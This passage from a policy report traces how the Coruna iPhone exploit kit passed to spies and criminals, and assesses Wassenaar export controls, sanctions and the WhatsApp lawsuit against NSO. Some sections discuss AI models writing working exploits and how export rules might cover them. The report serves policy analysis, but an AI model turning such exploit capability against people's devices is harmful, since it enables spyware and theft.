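The three users clearly used the same kit. Google found an identical framework delivering the same exploits on the Ukrainian sites, and then the same kit on the Chinese ones. The final program on the Chinese sites, however, was not what Google would expect from a spyware firm. It searched the victim's notes for bank details and recovery phrases, and had modules for 18 cryptocurrency apps. Its log messages were in Chinese, and Google thought an AI model might have written some of its comments. The criminals may therefore have had to write only this last program, the easiest part of the chain, and relied on somebody else's exploits to get past the iPhone's defences.

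Each new group was also less careful than the one before. The spyware customer and the espionage group chose their victims, but the criminals attacked vulnerable phones anywhere. They once put the debug version of the kit online, which is how Google learned the name Coruna and the developers' names for the individual exploits. They probably had little reason to be discreet, because Apple had already fixed the flaws and the kit was losing value as people updated their phones.

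iVerify called the criminal campaign the first known mass attack on iPhones, and Google found the kit on a very large number of websites. As for the number of phones, Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) refers to millions of users at risk because they had not installed updates. That is a measure of exposure, and the number of infections must be far smaller, since a phone also had to visit one of the sites.

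Google says it is "unclear" how the kit passed between the groups, but it suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. iVerify estimates that about half a dozen iPhone hacking kits are circulating on that market at any time. On 18 March 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on DarkSword, another iPhone exploit chain that several groups had adopted.

### The evidence for a link to Trenchant

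Coruna may also have come from Trenchant. The evidence for this comes from press interviews and researchers' inferences from the code, and it is much weaker than the evidence against Williams.

Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools said anonymously that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. iVerify considers it very likely that the kit was built for the US government. Its cofounder Rocky Cole was more careful, calling an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). The code contains extensive notes in fluent English, which are equally consistent with an American, British or Australian developer.

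The strongest technical evidence concerns Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian security firm Kaspersky discovered in 2023 on iPhones connected to its own office Wi-Fi. Russian officials blamed the NSA. Coruna uses two of the same flaws, but that overlap proves little by itself because details of the flaws had long been public and other researchers had written their own exploits for them.

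Kaspersky therefore compared the code and found that one of Coruna's kernel exploits was an updated version of the Triangulation exploit, with a check for iOS 17.2 and for processors that Apple released in late 2023. The check looks pointless, since Apple had fixed the flaws months before. Kaspersky's explanation is that all five kernel exploits share the same source code, so a check added for the newer exploits was also included when the developers rebuilt the old one. Kaspersky concluded that the same author had written the kernel exploits in both campaigns. The shared code is good evidence that one team maintained the framework for years, but it identifies the team as American only if the Russian accusation about Triangulation is correct.

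The same detail helps date the leak. Someone with the source code was still working on Coruna around December 2023, and a spyware firm's customer was using it by February 2025. The finished kit must have left its makers between those dates, unless a buyer obtained the source code and continued the work.

Williams was selling to Operation Zero throughout that period, and signed his $2 million contract at the start of it. It is established that he sold Trenchant's tools and that Coruna spread to criminals, but it is not yet proven that his sales led to the spread. A link is plausible because Operation Zero resold stolen tools and has Russian government customers, and the second known user of Coruna was probably Russian. Other facts weaken the case for a link: the first known user was a spyware firm's customer, Trenchant reportedly suspected a theft of Chrome exploits, and Williams admitted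 to selling only eight components, while Coruna has 23 exploits. The difference in numbers doesn't rule him out, because a single stolen tool could have contained several exploits.

### Which controls failed

Vetting was the first safeguard to fail, though an ordinary check would probably have found nothing. Williams had spent years in an intelligence agency. His spending, including more than $715,000 on holidays between 2022 and 2025, might have raised questions, but he earned over $775,000 in 2024 alone. Vetting is better at screening out people with a suspicious past than at detecting when a trusted person changes.

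The failure of internal access controls was more avoidable. The air gap did not stop Williams, who was allowed into the building with a hard drive, and the logs were of limited use because he could read them. If copying a tool had required a second person's approval, he would have needed an accomplice or a convincing excuse. Trenchant could also have given the inquiry to someone outside his chain of command, perhaps at L3Harris. That might have prevented the eighth sale, though not the first seven.

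No control on resale worked. Trenchant's promise to sell only to the United States and its allies did not bind Operation Zero, which had made no such promise. Nobody knows whether a contract prohibited Coruna's first known user from passing the kit on. If one did, it did not keep the kit from the Russians or the criminals.

The FBI caught the thief and ended his sales, but prosecution could not recover the copies. Prosecutors have not revealed what the tools attacked, so outsiders cannot tell whether Trenchant or its government customers reported the flaws to the software's makers after learning of the leak.

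Apple's patches gave the best protection against Coruna, and a phone with the latest version of iOS was safe whoever operated the kit. Apple had fixed the newest of the kit's browser flaws on 22 January 2024, in iOS 17.3, more than a year before Google first saw the kit and almost two years before the criminals used it. One of the kernel protections that Coruna could bypass stayed vulnerable until iOS 17.5, but attackers could not take advantage of this once the browser flaws were fixed, because the kit needed them to get into the phone. The kit also stopped running if the phone was in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off features attackers often use.

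The updates did not protect people who had not installed them, and owners of phones too old for iOS 16 may have had no fix to install when the criminals began their campaign. Google recorded the kit infecting an iPhone XR on iOS 15.8.5, a maintenance release for an old version of the system. For the browser flaw that affects this version, Google lists a fix only in iOS 16.2.

### The limits of trusted suppliers

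Some activists cited the Williams case to question whether private companies should develop exploits at all. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, disagreed, arguing that smaller agencies could not rely on the NSA instead. The NSA does not want to share its best exploits with agencies such as the FBI, which might have to reveal its methods in court. Uren expected governments to tighten personnel security but accepted that secrets would still sometimes leak. Moving the work into government would not have removed the risk either, since the NSA had already lost control of EternalBlue.

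The case suggests that limiting a capability to a few trusted suppliers reduces the number of people who could steal it, but that one person with full access can still undo the restriction, and the supplier may not find out for years. Governments that rely on such suppliers should treat secrecy as a way to gain time and have fixes ready for when it fails.

Stealing an AI model's parameters, the numbers set by training and needed to run it, should be easier to notice than stealing exploits because a leading model's parameters are far larger, although portable drives can hold a great deal. But the theft would do damage for longer. Apple could make Coruna useless against updated phones by fixing particular flaws, while a stolen model could go on finding new ones.

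## The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Netragard's US-only policy and Trenchant's short list of customers were private promises. The main attempt to write similar limits into law dates from December 2013, when 41 governments agreed through the Wassenaar Arrangement to require licenses for exports of hacking systems. The Arrangement coordinates its members' export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

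### One list, many laws

The Wassenaar Arrangement has kept lists of controlled goods since 1996. Members propose changes, and a change passes at the December meeting only if no member objects. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, explains that the Arrangement is not a treaty and cannot bind its members. Those members include Russia, Turkey, the United States and every EU country except Cyprus. Each government writes the agreed entries into its own law, and its own officials decide which exports to license, so one member can approve a sale that another would refuse, even when the wording and the customer are the same.

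Members also implement the controls at different speeds. The EU adopted the 2013 entries in October 2014, and they took effect at the end of that year (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019, *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*). The American version took effect only in March 2022.

Britain and France proposed the controls after the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 exposed how repressive governments used Western software to spy on dissidents. Human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya, while Privacy International and others pressed the British government to restrict such exports. In 2013 the two governments won agreement to add intrusion software to the Wassenaar control list, along with systems that search traffic across a national internet network for particular people.

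A British export official later gave a reason more closely tied to security. The official's slides in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017) mention cyber attacks by criminals and states, and companies that build attack toolkits. Protecting security and protecting human rights do not always rule out the same customers. For example, a friendly country's police force that spies on journalists is a human rights problem but hardly threatens the seller's country.

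### What the 2013 text controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) records three new entries for intrusion software and a definition of the term. To meet the definition, software must be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that the program runs instructions from outside. The exploit chain built on the picture flaw described earlier would qualify, because it escapes the phone's sandbox and runs the attacker's code. The program that then copies the owner's messages would also qualify.

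None of the three entries requires a licence for intrusion software itself. According to the British official's slides, this is because every instance of such software is different, and because any infected computer could otherwise be an export violation. A business traveller might have needed a licence to take an infected laptop abroad.

The entries control the items and information used to create and operate intrusion software, not the software itself. Two cover systems and programs specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it. The third covers "technology" for developing it, which in export law means the specific information needed to do so. Related entries cover the tools and know-how for building the listed systems. The definition of intrusion software excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, and anything published without restrictions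 on further distribution needs no licence. Access Now, a digital rights group, thought people misunderstood the controls partly because the definition is separate from them.

People disagreed about what this meant for the exploit trade. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy site, that they had meant to control surveillance systems such as FinFisher, not exploits. But exploits usually come with an explanation of how they work, which seems to count as technology for developing intrusion software. On a literal reading, a broker could email a finished exploit abroad without a licence but would need one to send the explanation. Vupen, the French exploit firm, assumed the controls applied to its products.

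A Just Security article also questioned whether intrusion software can be usefully distinguished from the software around it, for example whether a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, differs in any useful way from the code that installs it. If the controlled item is only the line of code that starts the installation, licensing it will do little to keep spyware from a dictator.

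### The American draft of 2015

The United States does not adopt Wassenaar entries automatically, so its security industry had a chance to object. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, published a draft rule titled *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. It would have required a licence to export to every destination except Canada, with hardly any exceptions beyond exports for the US government.

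The draft went further than the drafters in Vienna seem to have intended. It named penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks by attacking them. It also counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything with zero-day or rootkit capabilities, and they could have demanded the relevant source code from any applicant. American rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a researcher might have needed a licence to share this technology with a foreign colleague in the same office.

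The agency received almost 300 comments. Some commenters said a researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product would have to wait for a licence before warning the company. Others said the victim of an attack would be unable to send an infected machine to a specialist abroad. Security firms including Symantec and FireEye complained that the definition covered ordinary protective products, because these also hook into other programs and change how they run. In joint comments, the digital rights group EFF, Human Rights Watch and others documented abuses that such exports had made possible but warned that the rule would restrict research and testing tools (EFF, 2015).

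The agency published 32 answers to common questions to reassure its critics, but the answers increased their concern by implying that sending almost any exploit abroad could require a licence. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry groups that the United States would not implement the controls and would ask the other members to delete them.

Some of these fears may have been exaggerated. The EU had applied the same international text for over a year by then, and the British official's slides list bug bounty reports and malware samples as uncontrolled. But a researcher could not safely rely on a foreign official's slides. The American draft had also removed the exceptions that usually apply to such entries, so the objections were as much to the draft as to the Wassenaar text.

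### The 2017 exemptions and the second American rule

The other members refused to delete the entries. American negotiators, with technical experts from the industry on their team, failed to get narrower language in December 2016 and succeeded a year later. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three changes:

- The entries now cover systems for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything that operates or communicates with it.
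- Software that only delivers updates, with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, is exempt unless it installs intrusion software or a controlled tool.
- The controls on technology do not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

The American account dates all three to December 2017, but the British official's slides from that July contain the command-and-control wording, so members had probably agreed on that part earlier.

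The exemption for disclosure covers finding, reporting and analysing a vulnerability with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, if the purpose is to resolve it. Governments kept the right to check exporters' claims that they meet these conditions. Hinck noted that the changes left the broad definition of intrusion software in place, so they did not help security products unrelated to disclosure or incident response.

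The United States then published a second rule in October 2021 and brought it into force the following March. The rule drew only 12 comments.

| | Draft of May 2015 | Rule in force since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Exporters to every country but Canada | Mainly exporters to governments in countries of concern, to private users in the most sensitive of those countries, and to embargoed countries |
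| Vulnerability research | Covered if proprietary | Exempt if people exchange it to fix a flaw or respond to an incident |
| Intended use | Officials weigh it, including human rights, case by case | An exporter needs a licence if it has reason to know that the tool will affect a system without its owner's permission |

Most of the relief comes from a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets exporters ship controlled items without applying for a licence if they meet its conditions. The condition about the owner's permission separates penetration testers from spyware customers, which the Wassenaar definition does not do. The two may run nearly identical code, but the tester has the consent of the company under attack. Police with a warrant do not have the suspect's consent, so a lawful sale to police can still need a licence, and officials can examine the police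 force that is buying.

The law firm DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception highly fact-specific and useful for only a narrow set of exports. One commenter warned that companies would have to check whether a foreign researcher worked for a government before discussing a flaw. According to the Federal Register (2022), the agency accepted that this would sometimes happen but kept the requirement because governments could otherwise get the tools through private individuals. The agency also had to close a gap it had created. An exporter could have added encryption to a hacking tool and shipped it under the separate exception for encryption products, which did not have a condition about the system owner's consent.

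The same document contains some of the few published figures on the size of the controlled trade. In 2020, American companies made 980 shipments, worth about $39 million, in existing categories that the rule affected. Of these, 120 shipments worth $1.9 million went to countries where the exception would not apply. For the new entries the agency had no trade data at all. It took the total value of American telecommunications, computer and information services exports, multiplied it by the share of all exports that need a licence, assumed an average shipment of $40,000, and guessed that 0.6% of the shipments would fall under the new entries and qualify for the exception:

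$$\frac{55{,}657{,}000{,}000 \times 0.121}{40{,}000} \times 0.006 \approx 1{,}010$$

The result, 1,010 shipments, is weak evidence about hacking tools because almost every input describes some other trade. The figures also don't include the number of licences officials have refused, which would be more useful for judging the control.

### Licences and prosecutions in Europe

European governments had the controls seven years earlier, and their record is mixed. Italy made its first major decision on Hacking Team on 3 April 2015, three months after the EU entries took effect, when the economic development ministry allowed the firm to sell its spyware in 46 countries without seeking further permission. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked* lists Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among them.

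The ministry must have known about the risk. Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* recounts that the group had written to the Italian authorities in March 2014, with Citizen Lab's evidence that the governments of Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using the firm's software. The ministry withdrew the blanket licence at the end of March 2016. By then the leaked emails had been public for eight months, and the torture and killing of the graduate student Giulio Regeni in Egypt had strained relations between Rome and Cairo. The timing suggests that diplomacy influenced the decision at least as much as the leak did.

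Even then, Hacking Team could still sell within the EU, and it could export elsewhere if it obtained individual licences. Its spokesman told Motherboard that the company expected to get them (*Hacking Team Has Lost Its License to Export Spyware*).

Germany's best-known case concerns FinFisher, a group of spyware companies based in Munich. In 2015 it agreed to sell surveillance software to Turkey for more than €5 million, according to The Wire's *Germany Charges Executives for Selling Spyware to Turkey* (2023). Prosecutors say that its managers never applied for an export licence and, according to Today in the Markets' *German prosecutors file charges over illegal spyware sale to Turkey* (2023), routed the sale through a Bulgarian company. Bulgaria is in the EU, and most dual-use goods move within the EU without an export licence, so the German end of the deal would have looked like an ordinary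 domestic sale. Prosecutors allege that Turkish security services used the software against activists in 2017, through fake websites that appeared to be linked to an opposition leader.

According to ECCHR, a human rights law organisation in Berlin, prosecutors authorised searches of FinFisher's offices in October 2020 and announced that they had seized the companies' accounts. The group stopped trading and filed for insolvency in March 2022. Prosecutors charged four managers in May 2023, eight years after the deal. Turkey, the alleged customer, was a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement throughout, so a licensing officer can infer very little from membership about how a government will use spyware.

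The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation lets a government require a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance product by telling the exporter that the product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter who knows of such a use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. The decision therefore depends partly on whom the product is likely to be used against, which the technical entries on the list don't consider. However, the power doesn't cover every product that might help a spy, because the regulation defines cyber-surveillance products as those "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people.

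### Suppliers outside the Arrangement

Israel, the home of NSO Group, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its law adopts the Wassenaar controls automatically. Early in 2016 Israel tried to define intrusion software more precisely, and a few months later, according to Hinck, it substantially reduced the scope and strength of its licensing. Israeli spyware was therefore exported under roughly the same legal wording as Italian spyware, and in both countries the result depended on whom officials were willing to license.

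The American exception covers only some exports to Israel. An exporter generally needs a licence to supply the Israeli government, with narrow allowances for police and emergency teams that handle cyber incidents. Private Israeli firms can receive the same tools without a licence, unless the exporter has reason to expect unauthorised hacking. An exporter who knows that the customer makes spyware should therefore find it hard to use the exception.

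The United Arab Emirates, where Crowdfense is based, is also outside the Arrangement. A researcher in a member state may need a licence to send Crowdfense the details of an exploit, but the member state cannot control where Crowdfense sends them next. A firm that dislikes one country's licensing can also sometimes move to another. Russia is a member, but its membership does little to restrict Operation Zero. Russian officials would have to enforce the controls against a firm whose customers include the Russian government, and the firm's purchases from abroad are imports, which Russian export law does not restrict.

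### The case that the controls achieved something

The FinFisher case is the best evidence in the controls' favour. The licence requirement gave prosecutors an offence they could investigate without proving that anyone at the company took part in the hacking. FinFisher stopped trading after the searches and the seizure of its accounts, whereas publicity about its customers had not stopped it. Going by ECCHR's account, the investigation is the obvious cause of the company's insolvency, though it may not have been the only one.

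The controls also affected honest sellers. Just Security's *Changes to Export Control Arrangement Apply to Computer Exploits and More* reported that Vupen responded to the 2013 changes by limiting its sales to approved agencies in approved countries. Vupen announced this before the EU entries were in force. Its promise is hard to verify, and the firm closed in 2015, but a company that expects to need licences has a reason to turn down the customers most likely to get a licence refused. Italy's withdrawal of the blanket licence at least made each sale outside the EU a separate decision, with a named official responsible for it.

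Governments may also have refused many sales that never became public. Refused exports leave no victims for Citizen Lab to find, so the known cases overrepresent the controls' failures.

There is little evidence that the controls met the measure of success set out at the start, which is that barred users go without the software or at least pay more and wait longer for it. FinFisher's alleged customer got the software. Hacking Team's sales to Egypt had official approval, and its later decline followed a leak that also damaged the company. At most, the record supports the claim that the controls made evasion a crime and eventually helped to close one large vendor. That has some value, but the vendor did not file for insolvency until seven years after the sale, and its closure didn't take the spyware away from anyone who had it.

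### From control servers to AI models

The controls apply most clearly to a server that spyware customers use to send commands to infected phones and collect the results. Both the 2013 text and the later wording cover such a server because it exists for the command and control of intrusion software. The drafters had this kind of product in mind, and the definition works adequately for it.

Whether the controls cover a penetration-testing toolkit depends on how its maker distributes it. The British official's slides list commercial penetration-testing software as an example of a controlled item and open-source penetration-testing software as an example of an uncontrolled one, though the two may contain the same exploits and be equally useful to an attacker. The distinction makes sense in export law because a licence cannot keep a published program from anyone, but it also lets a developer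 escape the control by publishing the tool.

Sending a bug report abroad used to be the most worrying case. A good report includes a working exploit and explains how the flaw works, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Since 2017, an exemption has allowed the finder of the picture flaw to send such a report to a phone maker in another country. The exemption does not cover sending the same report to a foreign broker, because the broker does not intend to get the flaw fixed. This rule separates defence from attack fairly well because it depends on the recipient and the purpose instead of the code.

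A general AI model that can write exploits is much harder to fit into the text. It is not intrusion software, since it does not hide on anyone's computer or break through its defences. Another entry covers software for the "generation" of intrusion software, but only if that software is specially designed or modified for the purpose. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits to general improvements, which would mean that the model was not specially designed to generate them.

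A developer could bring a model within the entry by training it further on exploit writing, since the text also covers software "modified" for the purpose. A small model that a security firm has adapted for penetration testing might therefore need a licence, while a far more capable general model would not. Programs that direct a model through the steps of an attack raise the same problem. An elaborate program might count as specially designed, but Mythos Preview needed only an isolated computer and a short request, which leaves very little for a licence to cover.

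The technology entry might apply to what the model writes. If a user abroad asks for help with an exploit and the answer contains the information needed to develop it, the company may have exported controlled technology. An answer to a software maker that wants to fix the flaw would be exempt, so the company would have to work out who is asking and what they plan to do, millions of times a day. A licensing office that takes weeks over each application could not keep up. The entry does not cover a model whose developer has published its parameters without restrictions, because published software and technology need no licence.

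Deleting "specially designed" would extend the controls to general-purpose AI models, but also to most programming tools, because people write exploits with text editors, compilers and ordinary coding assistants. Critics of the 2015 draft already feared that it would control general programming environments, which were much harder to describe as exploit generators than current AI models are.

Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s intent fallacy*, argued that the trouble starts with defining dangerous software by its technical features without considering intent. This works for many goods on the list, but Bratus thought it failed for software in general. AI supports his argument in a slightly different way. The term "specially designed" does consider intent, but only the designer's intent when building the product, which for a general model reveals almost nothing about what a customer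 will do with it.

Regulators could use a performance threshold instead. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) already does this for computers, controlling those above 70 weighted teraflops, a measure of calculating speed. (Its entry for "neural computers" covers special hardware, not AI models.) An equivalent rule might control any model that can turn more than a certain share of known flaws into working exploits.

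Such a rule would avoid the argument about design, but a model's score is less stable than a computer's speed. It changes with the instructions, tools and number of attempts that the tester allows, and users can improve it after release. Members would also have to revise the threshold often. They raised the limit for computers from 3 to 8 weighted teraflops in 2013 and to 70 by 2022, and AI models have improved at writing exploits much faster than that. A threshold would still treat a hospital's security team and a criminal gang alike unless it included a condition like the American one on the owner's consent.

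### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Any of these amendments would need the agreement of every member, including Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of 2025, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to the control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) confirms that members still revised the lists that year, though the updates were smaller. No proposal to extend the intrusion software entries to AI models seems to have become public, but members negotiate in private.

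Governments have started to go around the deadlock. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025), in force since November 2025, is still based largely on the lists of Wassenaar and similar groups. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, it also includes, for the first time, emerging technologies on which those groups had not agreed. The EU could add AI models in the same way if its members wanted to, but it would face the same problem of defining what to control.

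The dispute came up again in June 2026, when the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, compared this with the fight over the 2015 draft, whose broad definition had threatened defenders' everyday tools. *From PGP to Mythos* called it the first real test of whether Washington could contain advanced AI with the measures it had tried on encryption and spyware. When an order covers particular models, officials do not have to show what the developer designed them for, but they must decide again each time a comparable model appears.

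## Sanctions, lawsuits and purchasing bans against spyware firms

The Wassenaar controls ran into trouble because they had to define a technology. Governments can avoid that problem by naming a company instead. In November 2021 the United States put NSO Group, the Israeli firm behind Pegasus, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Other measures bind different people. The United States later imposed financial sanctions on other spyware firms and limited its own agencies' spyware purchases, while WhatsApp fought NSO in court.

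| Measure | Whom it binds | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone supplying goods, software or know-how that come under US export law | Supplying them to the listed company without a licence | Buying from the company or investing in it |
| Treasury sanctions | Americans, including banks | Nearly all dealings with the listed person or company | Business that avoids Americans and their banks |
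| Court injunction | The company that lost the case | The conduct that the judge lists | The same conduct by customers and rivals |
| Executive Order 14093 | US federal agencies | Using spyware that they judge too risky | Purchases by state police and foreign governments |

### NSO after the listing

In 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security added four companies in Israel, Russia and Singapore to the Entity List (*Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List*, 2021). NSO and a second Israeli firm, Candiru, had supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy staff.

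The listing restricts what NSO can buy. *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* (2022), a note in an international law journal, describes it as a ban on exports from the United States to NSO. Suppliers can apply for a licence, but they face a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). An American company would therefore need a licence to send NSO a server or a test phone, and an American researcher would need one to sell it an exploit. The listing does not restrict NSO's own sales, so it could still sell Pegasus to any government that Israel allowed.

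The listing did NSO much more financial damage than a shortage of American servers would explain. NSO defaulted on $500 million of debt afterwards, and in 2023 its creditors foreclosed on its parent company, as The Record reported. Lenders and customers probably treated the listing as a warning against doing any business with NSO. Within weeks of the listing, Israel's defence ministry reportedly cut the number of countries to which Israeli firms could sell such tools from 102 to 37.

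The listing was not the only cause. Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors* explains that the loans had financed the purchase of NSO's shares from a private equity fund. That deal took place in 2019, so NSO already had heavy debts when the United States listed it. A company without them might have survived the same listing comfortably.

NSO's more recent finances are harder to judge. It lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, according to court filings and testimony reported by Calcalist. But people familiar with the company told the same newspaper that it had since come close to breaking even and had made a slight profit. Both accounts could be right if the recovery came in 2025. NSO was using the losses to argue that it could not afford a large damages award, while reports of a recovery would have made it more attractive to buyers.

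In October 2025 a group of American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy NSO for several tens of millions of dollars. They now control it. TechSpot reports that David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, has become executive chairman and hopes to use his American connections. The Entity List did not prevent the purchase, because it does not bar Americans from owning a listed company. Israel still regulates NSO's exports, according to heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*.

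NSO's new owners have not got the company removed from the blacklist. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) still described it as blacklisted in June, and no removal had become public by early December.

### What WhatsApp won

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 after an attack with Pegasus on about 1,400 WhatsApp users. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025), NSO reverse-engineered WhatsApp's code, built a modified version of the app, and used it to install Pegasus on phones through WhatsApp's servers. NSO then redesigned its software to get around WhatsApp's security fixes. WhatsApp counted three such routes and said that even the lawsuit had not deterred NSO.

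On 20 December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled without a trial that NSO was liable for breaking a federal and a California law against computer intrusion, and for breaching WhatsApp's terms of service. *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*, by Meta's law firm Davis Polk, adds that the judge thought NSO should face penalties for withholding evidence and disobeying court orders.

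A jury then had to decide only how much NSO should pay. It awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, about 376 times as much. Hamilton reduced the punitive part to nine times the compensation, the most she thought the US Constitution allowed in this case. The total became

$$444{,}719 + (9 \times 444{,}719) = 4{,}447{,}190$$

A higher multiple would have required "particularly egregious" conduct. Hamilton thought courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era to put NSO's behaviour in that category, though she left room for later courts to do so. The final award, confirmed in Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025), is less than the $5 million that Crowdfense advertises as its lowest price for a zero-click iPhone exploit chain. A spyware firm could treat that amount as an ordinary business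 expense.

The permanent injunction was a greater threat to NSO. It bars the company from reverse-engineering WhatsApp's code, creating WhatsApp accounts, and developing or selling technology that uses the platform, and requires it to delete code related to WhatsApp. NSO told the court that such an order could put it out of business. Its head of research had earlier answered "this is our business" when asked whether the company still worked on getting around WhatsApp's security.

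Hamilton's reasoning could help other technology companies defend themselves against spyware firms. NSO argued that any harm fell on the users, not on WhatsApp. Hamilton replied that privacy was part of what WhatsApp was selling, so secretly reading its users' messages damaged its business. But she refused to consider who the 1,400 users were, so the case does not distinguish a government that spies on journalists from one that tracks kidnappers.

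The injunction covers WhatsApp but not Facebook, Instagram or any other company's service, and it excludes NSO's government customers, who were never parties to the case. Hamilton removed a clause that would have made NSO certify its compliance, so WhatsApp has to catch any violation itself.

In June 2026 WhatsApp asked the judge to hold NSO in contempt, saying it had found attempts to trick people into clicking malicious links. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, describes the evidence, a declaration by one of Meta's security engineers about 23 new accounts. The engineer wrote that the accounts' registration patterns, devices and links to known NSO systems matched earlier NSO testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how it had detected the accounts, because spyware firms could use the details to avoid detection. On 16 October Judge Hamilton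 ruled that the evidence was not "clear and convincing" and that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the evidence it provided.

Having to disclose security information in court is a serious weakness in lawsuits as a restraint on spyware. Apple had already dropped its own case against NSO in September 2024, partly because continuing risked exposing such information. Access Now's lawyer told Smalley that requiring these disclosures would give the industry complete impunity. That goes too far, since WhatsApp had won on liability, but the evidence for that win concerned old attacks. A company trying to enforce an injunction has to reveal methods it is still using. Filing the details under seal would keep them from the public, though probably not from NSO's lawyers.

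The injunction has stayed in force during NSO's appeal. CyberScoop reported that NSO asked to suspend it for that period, arguing among other things that the order would keep the US government from using NSO's products. Hamilton refused in December 2025, according to The Record's *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp*. The appeal was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in May 2026, when the press freedom group CPJ (2026) and ten other organisations filed a brief supporting the injunction.

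NSO had warned of "potentially existential" injuries, but neither the listing nor the injunction put Pegasus out of use. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that Pegasus had been used that year to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests. Starks (2026), in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*, reports that this was the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that the researchers had confirmed. The case does not show a breach of the injunction, since Pegasus can reach a phone by other routes and the customer was presumably a government.

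### Intellexa and the sanctions on people

Intellexa sells spyware called Predator through companies in several countries. In 2023 the US Commerce Department put four of them, in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and North Macedonia, on its Entity List (HSToday, *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List*). A group like this can replace a listed company with a new one fairly easily. In 2024 the Treasury therefore sanctioned people as well as companies, beginning with Intellexa's founder, the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian. A person cannot take on a new identity abroad as easily as a company can, and anyone whose bank fears American penalties has a strong reason to leave the business.

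At the end of December 2025, the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of these people, Sara Hamou, Andrea Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2025). A US official said they had petitioned for removal and taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. If so, the sanctions persuaded them to quit, as sanctions on individuals should. But the Treasury did not publish its evidence, so others in the trade could just as easily conclude that hiring a good lawyer is enough to get sanctions lifted.

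Google's researchers reported in December 2025 that Intellexa was still obtaining and using new exploits despite the sanctions, and linked it to 15 zero-days since 2021. The sanctions may have made new exploits harder for Intellexa to pay for, but they did not cut it off from its suppliers.

Amnesty International also found evidence in 2025 that Intellexa could remotely access its customers' systems. This matters because spyware firms usually answer reports of abuse by saying that only the customer operates the software and sees the results, as NSO has long said. On 2 December 2026, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, claimed that NSO "had full access" to what Poland's previous government collected with Pegasus (Starks 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Prosecutors had announced charges against nine people the day before.

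Tusk was one of the targets and is a political opponent of that government, so his statement is weak evidence by itself. Amnesty makes a more limited and better supported claim about NSO. It concluded from NSO's own documents that the firm runs the servers that deliver Pegasus and relay its data, and that it monitors customers' systems. NSO could do all of this without being able to read anyone's messages.

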